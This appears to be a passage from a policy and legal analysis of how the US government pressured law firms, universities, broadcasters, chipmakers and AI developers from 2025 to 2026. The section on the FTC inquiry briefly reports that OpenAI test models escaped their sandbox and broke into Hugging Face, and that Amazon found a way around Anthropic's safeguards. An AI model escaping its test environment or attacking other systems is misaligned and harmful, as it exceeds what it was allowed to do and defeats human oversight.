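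Judge Howell held that the Perkins Coie order retaliated against the firm for its speech and choice of clients, violated the clients' right to counsel, and forced contractors to reveal their ties to the firm. She relied partly on *Vullo*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling on indirect pressure. Telling other companies that they could lose government work because of their choice of lawyer is a use of state power, which goes beyond any customer's freedom not to hire Perkins Coie.

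The government appealed all four rulings. On 2 March 2026 it asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss its appeals, but it changed its mind the next day, and the court allowed the appeals to continue. At the hearing on 14 May, Paul Clement argued for the firms that the clearance precedents concerned decisions about individuals, not about everyone at several firms. He gave the example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual check, Texas Lawbook reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026), the government had gained little ground. As of 20 July, the court had not ruled.

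The firms are most likely to lose on appeal over security clearances. The government could win on that issue without reviving the rest of the orders, because an argument about access to secrets doesn't justify threatening the contracts of a firm's clients.

### The deals

Paul Weiss was the only firm to settle after receiving an order. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism, and agreed to end its diversity policies. In his order withdrawing the sanctions, Trump said that the firm had acknowledged "wrongdoing" by Mark Pomerantz, a former partner who had worked on a criminal investigation of Trump. Pomerantz denied any wrongdoing.

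Brad Karp, then the firm's chairman, told staff that the order could easily have destroyed it. Clients had said they would leave, and Karp thought winning in court would not bring them back, because they would still see the firm as out of favour with the administration. His concern was reasonable, because a judge who blocks an order still can't make companies keep lawyers they now regard as a liability.

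Eight more firms settled before Trump issued any order against them. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman and Simpson Thacher each promised $125 million of free work, while Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank and Cadwalader each promised $100 million. That brought the total promised to $940 million. According to Members of Congress (2025), Willkie agreed to do free work and change its hiring policy in return for a promise not to issue an order against it.

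The settlements weakened the government's claim that the firms were security risks, as the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus brief of Former Senior Government Officials* (2026) argues. If Paul Weiss's staff could not be trusted with secrets on 14 March, a promise of free legal work a week later would not have made them more trustworthy.

OPB's *Trump's deals with law firms are like deals 'made with a gun'* (2025) reported that some veteran lawyers doubted the agreements were legally valid. The agreements were also vague, and Bloomberg Law (2025) reported in June that the nine firms were changing little to meet their commitments. In a letter quoted in AlterNet's *'Complete independence'*, A&O Shearman insisted that its agreement did not let the administration choose the firm's clients or cases. The ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* noted that some firms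 helped the government with trade deals, but some also took cases against the administration.

### Columbia and Harvard

The administration put pressure on universities mainly through their research money. On 7 March 2025, the day after the Perkins Coie order, it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia. It said Columbia had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment during protests over the war in Gaza. A letter the following week listed conditions for talks about restoring the money, including new disciplinary rules and outside control of the department that covers the Middle East. Columbia accepted most of the demands on 21 March but did not get the money back.

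Columbia and the government did not reach a full settlement until July. Columbia agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to resolve employment discrimination claims. It also accepted an independent monitor and agreed to provide admissions data. In return, the government restored most of the grants and let Columbia compete for new ones. Columbia admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement stated that the government could not dictate whom it hired or admitted, or what its academics said.

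On 11 April 2025 the government sent Harvard a longer list of demands. It wanted changes to the university's governance, admissions and hiring, an end to its diversity programmes, and an outside audit of "viewpoint diversity" in every department. Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants, and Harvard sued a week later. The administration then threatened Harvard's tax exemption and tried to stop it from enrolling foreign students, but a judge blocked the enrolment ban.

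The government argued that Harvard had violated Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money, by tolerating antisemitism. It also said that agencies could end grants that no longer served their priorities, and that a dispute over grant money belonged in a specialist court for claims against the government.

On 3 September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She agreed that the university had been too slow to deal with antisemitism, but found little connection between that problem and the research the government had stopped funding. She held that the government froze the money to retaliate against Harvard for refusing its demands. The government had also skipped the steps, such as a hearing, that Title VI requires before an agency cuts off money.

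Harvard began receiving some of the money again that month. But the health department started a process that could bar the university from all federal funding, and the government appealed in December. In February 2026 Trump demanded $1 billion from the university, the Justice Department sued for its admissions records, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would end its military education programmes there.

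### Suing compared with settling

| Target | What the government took or threatened | What the target gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey | Clearances, building access, clients' contracts | No concessions | Won in district court; appeal undecided in July 2026 |
| Paul Weiss | The same | $40 million of free work; changes to diversity policy | Order withdrawn |
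| Eight other firms | The prospect of a similar order | $900 million of free work in total; changes to hiring policy | No order |
| Columbia | About $400 million in grants and contracts | $221 million, a monitor and admissions data | Most grants restored |
| Harvard | $2.2 billion in grants, foreign students, tax exemption | No settlement by February 2026 | Won in September 2025; government appealed |

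The law firms that sued were also harmed. Some reported anxious clients and lost business, and the government suspended the security clearances of one lawyer at Jenner & Block and two at WilmerHale. But their reputations improved, and by June 2025 eleven companies, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, were reportedly moving work to firms that had not settled.

Observers disagree about how the settling firms fared. A comment piece, Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), said that they had lost partners and clients. Several prominent litigators did leave Paul Weiss in May 2025 to start their own firm. Masnick's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026) reports that the legal commentator David Lat thought things had not gone so badly for the firms, but disagrees with him. The firms that settled and those that fought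 also had different businesses from the start. Susman Godfrey makes its money from litigation, so a public fight with the government advertises its services. Kirkland & Ellis earns much of its money from corporate deals, and clients want the firm handling those deals to be on good terms with regulators.

The firms remained exposed after settling. Judge Howell had said in 2025 that the published terms seemed only to "forestall, rather than eliminate" the threat of an order. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 firms, including all nine that had settled. It sought records of the deals and of the firms' contacts with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit by the American Bar Association against what it calls a policy of intimidating law firms.

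The department said it wanted the association to get the information from its own members instead of from a presidential adviser, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals* (2026). The New York Times reported, in a passage Masnick quoted, that some firms feared resisting would bring the executive order they had settled to avoid.

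The orders also affected firms that the government never named. Reuters found a sharp decline in major firms challenging government policies. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reported that small firms, less afraid of retribution, had taken on an outsize share of such cases. The four court victories do not seem to have reversed the decline. A firm can avoid the risk of an order by declining a case, and nobody can sue over that decision.

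### How far the comparison reaches AI vendors

The later order barring defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic most closely resembles the contracting section of the Perkins Coie order. Both put pressure on clients that had done nothing the government objected to. Those clients had little reason to fight, since they could switch to another law firm or, with more effort, another AI model.

WilmerHale, the law firm that had defeated the order against itself, also represented Anthropic in its dispute. A California judge held that blacklisting Anthropic was retaliation for the company's public criticism, and Law360 then ranked WilmerHale first in a weekly list of legal successes.

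But Claude was running on classified military networks, whereas the government did not depend on Perkins Coie for anything important. Anthropic had some bargaining power because replacing its models would take the Pentagon time and money. The Pentagon also had to know whether it could rely on Claude, which gave the government a more plausible justification than it had for targeting Perkins Coie over whom the firm had represented in 2016.

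The law firms that settled made vague promises and could decide for themselves how much to deliver, but an AI vendor that settled by accepting an "any lawful use" term would lose its contractual right to object as soon as it signed.

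## Merger approvals, licences and investigations as pressure, 2025 to 2026

The orders against law firms took away things the firms already had. A regulator can also get concessions by holding back an approval a company is waiting for, or by opening an investigation that is expensive whatever the outcome. The two US agencies that matter most here are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and the use of the airwaves, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

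### Why a pending approval gives leverage

Anyone who wants to buy a television station or a mobile network needs the FCC's consent to take over its licences. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the commission may consent only if the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The act doesn't define the phrase, and the buyer has to show that the deal meets this standard.

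The FTC and the Justice Department have less freedom than the FCC, because to stop a merger they generally have to persuade a judge that it may substantially lessen competition. The FCC can send a deal it doubts to a hearing before an administrative judge, which takes so long that companies often give up. It can also leave a deal undecided, because its 180-day deadline is a target it sets for itself and can miss.

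Waiting for merger approval is costly because lenders' commitments expire, staff leave, and merger agreements usually have an end date after which either side may withdraw. If delay costs a buyer $2 million a day, a policy change that costs almost nothing and brings approval a week sooner saves it about $14 million.

Courts rarely review the concessions companies make to get mergers approved. The company makes its promise in a letter, which the FCC cites when it approves the deal. Once the merger is approved, the company has no reason to sue, and outsiders who object to the promise must first show that it harmed them. *Vullo* forbids officials to coerce speech with regulatory threats, but a plaintiff has to prove there was a threat, and a letter that calls the promise voluntary is evidence that there wasn't.

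Supporters of the 2025 concessions can fairly point out that regulators had long asked merging companies for things unrelated to competition, even before the Trump administration. When the FCC approved Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal in 2011, for example, Comcast promised cheap internet access for poor families and made commitments on diversity.

### Phone companies and diversity programmes

Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. In March, Carr told Bloomberg that companies seeking the FCC's approval should "get busy" ending diversity programmes that he considered discriminatory. He argued that discrimination is unlawful and that the FCC could hardly find a deal with a discriminating company to be in the public interest. The companies generally described their programmes as lawful efforts to recruit and keep staff.

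| Buyer | Deal | Written promise to the FCC | FCC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Frontier, $20 billion | 15 May 2025 | 16 May 2025 |
| T-Mobile | Most of UScellular's wireless business, $4.4 billion | 8 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 |
| Skydance | Paramount, $8 billion | 22 July 2025 | 24 July 2025 |

All three promised to end or do without diversity programmes. AT&T did the same in December 2025 while waiting for permission to buy about $1 billion of spectrum from UScellular. Carr had stated the condition publicly and the phone companies addressed their letters to him, so the evidence of a link does not rest only on the short gaps between promise and approval. It is harder to tell how much he influenced the companies' decisions, because many American companies were cutting such programmes in 2025 without a merger pending.

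### Paramount, CBS and broadcast licences

Skydance, a film studio, agreed in July 2024 to merge with Paramount, which owns the CBS network. The merger needed the FCC's approval because CBS owns 28 local television stations. That October Trump sued CBS for $10 billion, which he later raised to $20 billion, alleging that the programme *60 Minutes* had deceptively edited an interview with his election opponent, Kamala Harris. CBS called the suit meritless, and many First Amendment lawyers agreed.

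Carr said in November 2024 that a complaint to the FCC about the same interview would probably come up in the merger review. His predecessor dismissed the complaint in January 2025, and Carr revived it within days of taking over. On 1 July 2025 Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million, which was to go to legal fees and his future presidential library. Paramount did not apologise but agreed that *60 Minutes* would publish transcripts of future interviews with presidential candidates.

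Three weeks later Skydance wrote to the FCC. Besides the promise on diversity programmes, it agreed to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS, and to ensure that the network's programming reflected a range of viewpoints. The commission approved the merger two to one. Anna Gomez, its only Democrat, dissented and accused the agency of pressing Paramount into a private settlement and then imposing controls on newsroom decisions. In September the company appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, as ombudsman.

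Carr and Paramount both denied that the lawsuit was connected to the review. The FCC openly relied on the ombudsman and the diversity policy when it approved the deal, so nobody disputes that those were concessions to the government. It is less clear that the $16 million was one, because the FCC never asked for it in writing. The best evidence of a connection is that the lawsuit and the revived complaint were about the same interview, and that Carr had tied the complaint to the merger before the review ended.

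The Communications Act forbids the FCC from censoring broadcasters, so CBS would have had a strong case in court if the commission had ordered it to appoint someone to police bias.

The FCC can apply similar pressure through licences that a broadcaster already holds. In September 2025 Carr suggested that ABC stations could face regulatory action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates, needed FCC approval at the time to buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. Within hours of Carr's comments, Nexstar said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. ABC then suspended the programme for less than a week. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision.

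A year later the FCC was investigating Disney's ABC stations. A bipartisan group of former senior FCC officials asked a federal court in Washington to stop the investigation, according to Law360's *Ex-FCC Leaders Call ABC Probe Attack On Free Speech*. In December, Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026) counted a court win for the network among Trump's defeats over free speech.

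### The Omnicom order

The FTC obtained its best-known concession of 2025 from two advertising companies. Omnicom wanted to buy Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, which would create the world's largest advertising group. On 23 June the FTC allowed the deal, subject to a consent order, a settlement that binds the companies without a trial. The order bars the merged company from agreements or practices that steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological content. Individual advertisers may still tell the company where they don't want their advertisements to appear.

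The FTC defended the order on competition grounds. Rivals who jointly refuse to deal with someone can violate antitrust law, and coordination gets easier when there are fewer large advertising agencies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson believed that agencies had already coordinated boycotts of conservative outlets. Critics replied that choosing where to advertise is often a form of expression, and that the order singled out choices made for political reasons.

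This is the most instructive merger case for AI vendors. The order stopped a supplier from applying its own policy and left each customer free to choose. An "any lawful use" term has much the same effect on an AI company's usage policy.

Omnicom agreed to the order, but NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, challenged it despite not being a party to the merger. NewsGuard says the final version keeps the merged company from using its ratings. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that at a hearing in October 2026, appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the merger settlement and a separate FTC investigation had caused. Omnicom would not have faced that question if it had challenged the order.

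### Media Matters fights an investigation

Media Matters is a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors American news media. In 2023 it reported that large companies' ads were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in several countries. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, but federal judges blocked them as probable retaliation.

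The FTC followed on 20 May 2025 with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena it can issue without a judge's approval. The agency was investigating whether groups such as Media Matters had helped organise advertiser boycotts. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand covered "all analyses or studies" the group had carried out or commissioned on digital advertising, the data and code behind them, its budgets, and its communications with anyone about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation.

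A company that ignores such a demand faces no immediate penalty. The FTC has to ask a court to enforce it, and judges usually agree if the agency has authority over the subject and the documents are reasonably relevant. Media Matters sued on 23 June without waiting for the FTC to go to court. It was represented by Susman Godfrey and Covington & Burling, two of the firms Trump had targeted that spring. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Media Matters said the demand had already chilled its reporting, damaged its partnerships and made it harder to raise money and keep staff.

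The FTC argued that no court could hear the complaint until the agency tried to enforce its demand. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan disagreed, and on 15 August she barred the agency from enforcing the demand while the case continued. She called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". Much of the evidence came from officials' statements. The ACLU of D.C. supported Media Matters in court, and its *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites many public remarks by Ferguson and others about "progressives" and "leftists" silencing conservatives.

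That result is unusual. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, said that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena, and that it is "almost unheard of" for a court to block one before the agency has tried to enforce it.

In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the injunction. The majority limited its reasoning to "the unique and (thus far) undisputed facts of this case", as quoted in MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. Judge Justin Walker dissented, finding the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

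The appeals court heard full argument on 13 April 2026. A week later the FTC said it had withdrawn the demand and asked to drop its appeal, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May. Media Matters kept its documents, but it had spent most of a year in litigation with the agency. By withdrawing the demand, the FTC also avoided a full appeals ruling that other companies could have cited.

Defeating a demand for documents doesn't prevent a lawsuit. In May 2026 a federal court found that the FTC's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The agency sued the nonprofit the following month, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

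### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over the safety of their products. A senior official told Reuters that the investigation aimed to uncover dangers to consumers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

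In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late September companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also just halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests.

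The investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so these incidents don't fully explain it. The official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent. The FTC has not said publicly what the earlier concerns were.

On 14 October the agency sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson confirmed them the next day. The stated subject was possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. According to the Axios report *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the FTC asked for:

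- documents on security incidents
- documents on the companies' safeguards
- marketing materials
- documents on privacy policies

On 26 October the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received them too, but did not name the companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

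OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the first reports included no statement from Anthropic. Anthropic did address the investigation in its IPO filing, published on the day of the testimony demands. It warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

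### Does the investigation concern use restrictions?

No published evidence connects the FTC's investigation to Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, or to any other company's limits on government use. The investigation began after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but the timing doesn't establish a motive. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not blacklisted, and METR, which sells no model and so has no use restrictions to drop.

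The documents the agency requested fit its stated purpose. A request about safeguards could produce material on usage policies, but the agency would need to see the safeguards to find out how a model broke into another company's systems. Ferguson has also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, which if anything pressures them to tighten limits.

Consumer protection law is an awkward tool for making a company drop a restriction. The FTC can act against practices that deceive consumers, or that cause them substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A company that advertised a ban on mass surveillance would be open to a charge of deception if it secretly allowed the surveillance, but not for keeping the ban.

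In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs would require deception. The order targeted state legislatures, but an agency that accepted the theory that altering truthful outputs can be deceptive might try to apply it to changes a company makes by choice, which could include how it trains a model. There is no public sign that the FTC has done so in this investigation.

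Ferguson's one criticism of the companies' politics was that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into demanding regulation that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors. In the Media Matters case, the chairman's remarks about his targets' views helped persuade a judge that the FTC was retaliating. The "moat" remark is much weaker evidence of retaliation, because it was about the industry's lobbying for regulation and the FTC can point to real security incidents as an independent reason to investigate.

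Anthropic's filing is more suggestive, though it describes risks rather than findings. The company wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), it told investors that it might face investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic did not name Trump in the filing, though he had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". The company said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy.

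Work visas are among the approvals Anthropic worries about. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, which are for specialised jobs, to work at Anthropic in the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. A threat to those visas would put pressure on the company through its staff, but Anthropic did not report that any had been refused for political reasons.

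Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the filing's prediction of disproportionate scrutiny. So far there is little evidence of such scrutiny. Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony, but the agency says people elsewhere received them too. Comparing the demands would show whether the FTC is treating Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but neither company has published them.

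### Antitrust and other threats against AI developers

Governments could easily use antitrust law to pressure AI companies that depend on a few large investors and suppliers. In January 2024 the FTC, then under Democratic chair Lina Khan, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Britain's competition authority examined Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and cleared both later that year. Officials justified these inquiries by saying that large technology firms might gain control of a new market, and did not cite the AI developers' political views or usage policies.

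Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. Such warnings are standard, and the company did not report any threat. As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a US official threatening an AI developer with antitrust action because of its use restrictions or its politics.

Officials have, however, threatened AI companies over what their chatbots say. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group complained that some of their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records and suggested that the answers might violate the state's law against deceptive business practices. He openly based the threat on political content, which makes it the clearest known example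 of a regulatory threat against AI developers over politics. But he objected to chatbots' opinions of the president, and the companies could have satisfied him without giving up any limit on how governments use their models.

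## Export licences as bargaining leverage, 2025 to 2026

A company that needs an export licence cannot make the sale until it has one, whereas a company waiting for merger approval can usually keep selling its products. The US government can impose a licence requirement overnight by private letter. In 2025 it used this power to obtain a share of chipmakers' revenue in China. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

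### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate technology exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Most American exports need no licence, but an exporter may have to apply for one if the sale involves an item, buyer or use that BIS lists as sensitive. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

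The law defines exports broadly. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, that is a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. The rules also apply when American technology moves from one foreign country to another, and they cover many goods that foreign factories make with it, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

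BIS has wide discretion over licences. It can review a type of export with a "presumption of denial" or case by case, switch between the two, and attach conditions. It can also tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export by sending an "is-informed" letter, which the government does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

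BIS can also leave its own rules unenforced. In January 2025, under President Biden, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would withdraw the rule, but it did not formally do so until November 2026. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to weigh the risks and make their own decisions about compliance.

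Companies have limited recourse in court because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law they normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. The act also lets BIS skip public consultation, a power it relied on in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). An exporter can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would be suing the agency that decides its future licence applications.

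### Nvidia and AMD agree to share revenue

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed its H20 chip for China to stay within earlier American export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplier orders it could not use. Its rival AMD warned that a similar requirement for its MI308 chip could cost it up to $800 million.

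In July, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks over China's supply of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

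On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25%. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and required an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it left the country.

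The table applies the 15% share to sales figures that the two companies published.

| Sales | Amount | 15% share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 sales before the licence requirement, February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $690 million |
| H20 sales Nvidia expected to lose, May to July 2025 | $8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Nvidia's actual H20 sales, August to October 2025 | About $50 million | $7.5 million at most |
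| AMD's MI308 sales in China, October to December 2025 | About $390 million | About $58 million |

The first two rows show why the companies accepted. On $8 billion of sales, Nvidia would have kept $6.8 billion after paying the government, and without a licence it would have earned nothing. The other two rows show how little revenue there was to share. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia had few customers even though the American government had given it permission to sell. In late February 2026, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China.

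### Can the government charge for a licence?

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court enforced this ban strictly in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), unanimously striking down a harbour charge on exports. The government had called the charge a user fee, but it depended on the value of the cargo rather than how much the exporter used the port. A 15% share of revenue has the same weakness, because it is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence.

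The 2018 act presents a second obstacle. It forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

The White House said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the deal. The administration can argue that the companies agreed to pay, so the money is neither a tax nor a fee. It can also argue that the constitutional ban covers goods exported from an American state, while a chip made in Taiwan can go straight to China. The first argument is weaker, because a company that cannot sell without paying has little choice, and if consent were enough, an agency could avoid the ban on fees by asking every applicant to agree to one.

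The administration gave the 25% share a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under a 1962 law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff applies to chips that enter the United States for testing before they go to China. It is formally a tax on imports, but opponents can argue that it is effectively a tax on exports, because these chips enter the country only to leave it again.

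Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to challenge the payments, but they had little reason to sue because they wanted the licences. The same is true of companies that make concessions to get a merger approved.

The deals also weakened the security case for the controls, since a payment does not change what a chip can do or who uses it. Officials answered that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprives Huawei, China's main chip designer, of customers. That is a reason to allow the sales, but not for the government to take a share.

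Washington has also used export controls to bargain with China itself. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Chinese developers can avoid the limits on chip exports by renting computing power in other countries. BIS tried to prevent this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

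According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

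A data centre that already provides this much computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gave an early indication of the effects. People familiar with the companies said Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the restrictions could delay it until 2027. Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had made it harder for others to train on their models'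 answers.

The rule has a security purpose that fits its terms. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said remote access should not let customers get around limits on physical shipments. It also said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury has led trade talks with China, so its involvement is some reason to think the rule could also be used as bargaining leverage.

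American AI developers are much less exposed to chip controls than Moonshot. They need no export licence for chips they use at home, and the new requirement for the five countries exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. But in June 2026 the government used export law to cut off foreign customers' and foreign employees' access to Anthropic's newest models.

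### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, and Mythos 5, a related model whose hacking abilities were more freely available. On 12 June 2026, it received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model anywhere or to provide it to any "foreign person" (Bloomberg, 2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

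The government was concerned that foreign military intelligence agencies, such as China's or Russia's, might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Amazon had reportedly told officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged the government's trust, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call.

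Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company said no safeguard is perfect and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

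Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) judged that there was public evidence for the risk but no precedent for the remedy. The law firm identified several legal problems:

- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner in the world.
- BIS had stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the software itself, is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models in this way.
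- Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

The letter to Anthropic cited a power to control "emerging" technologies that requires consultation and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned whether Commerce had met those requirements. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler testified in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

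No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act and other laws allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The government therefore kept two major products off the market for more than two weeks without having to defend its authority in court.

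### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

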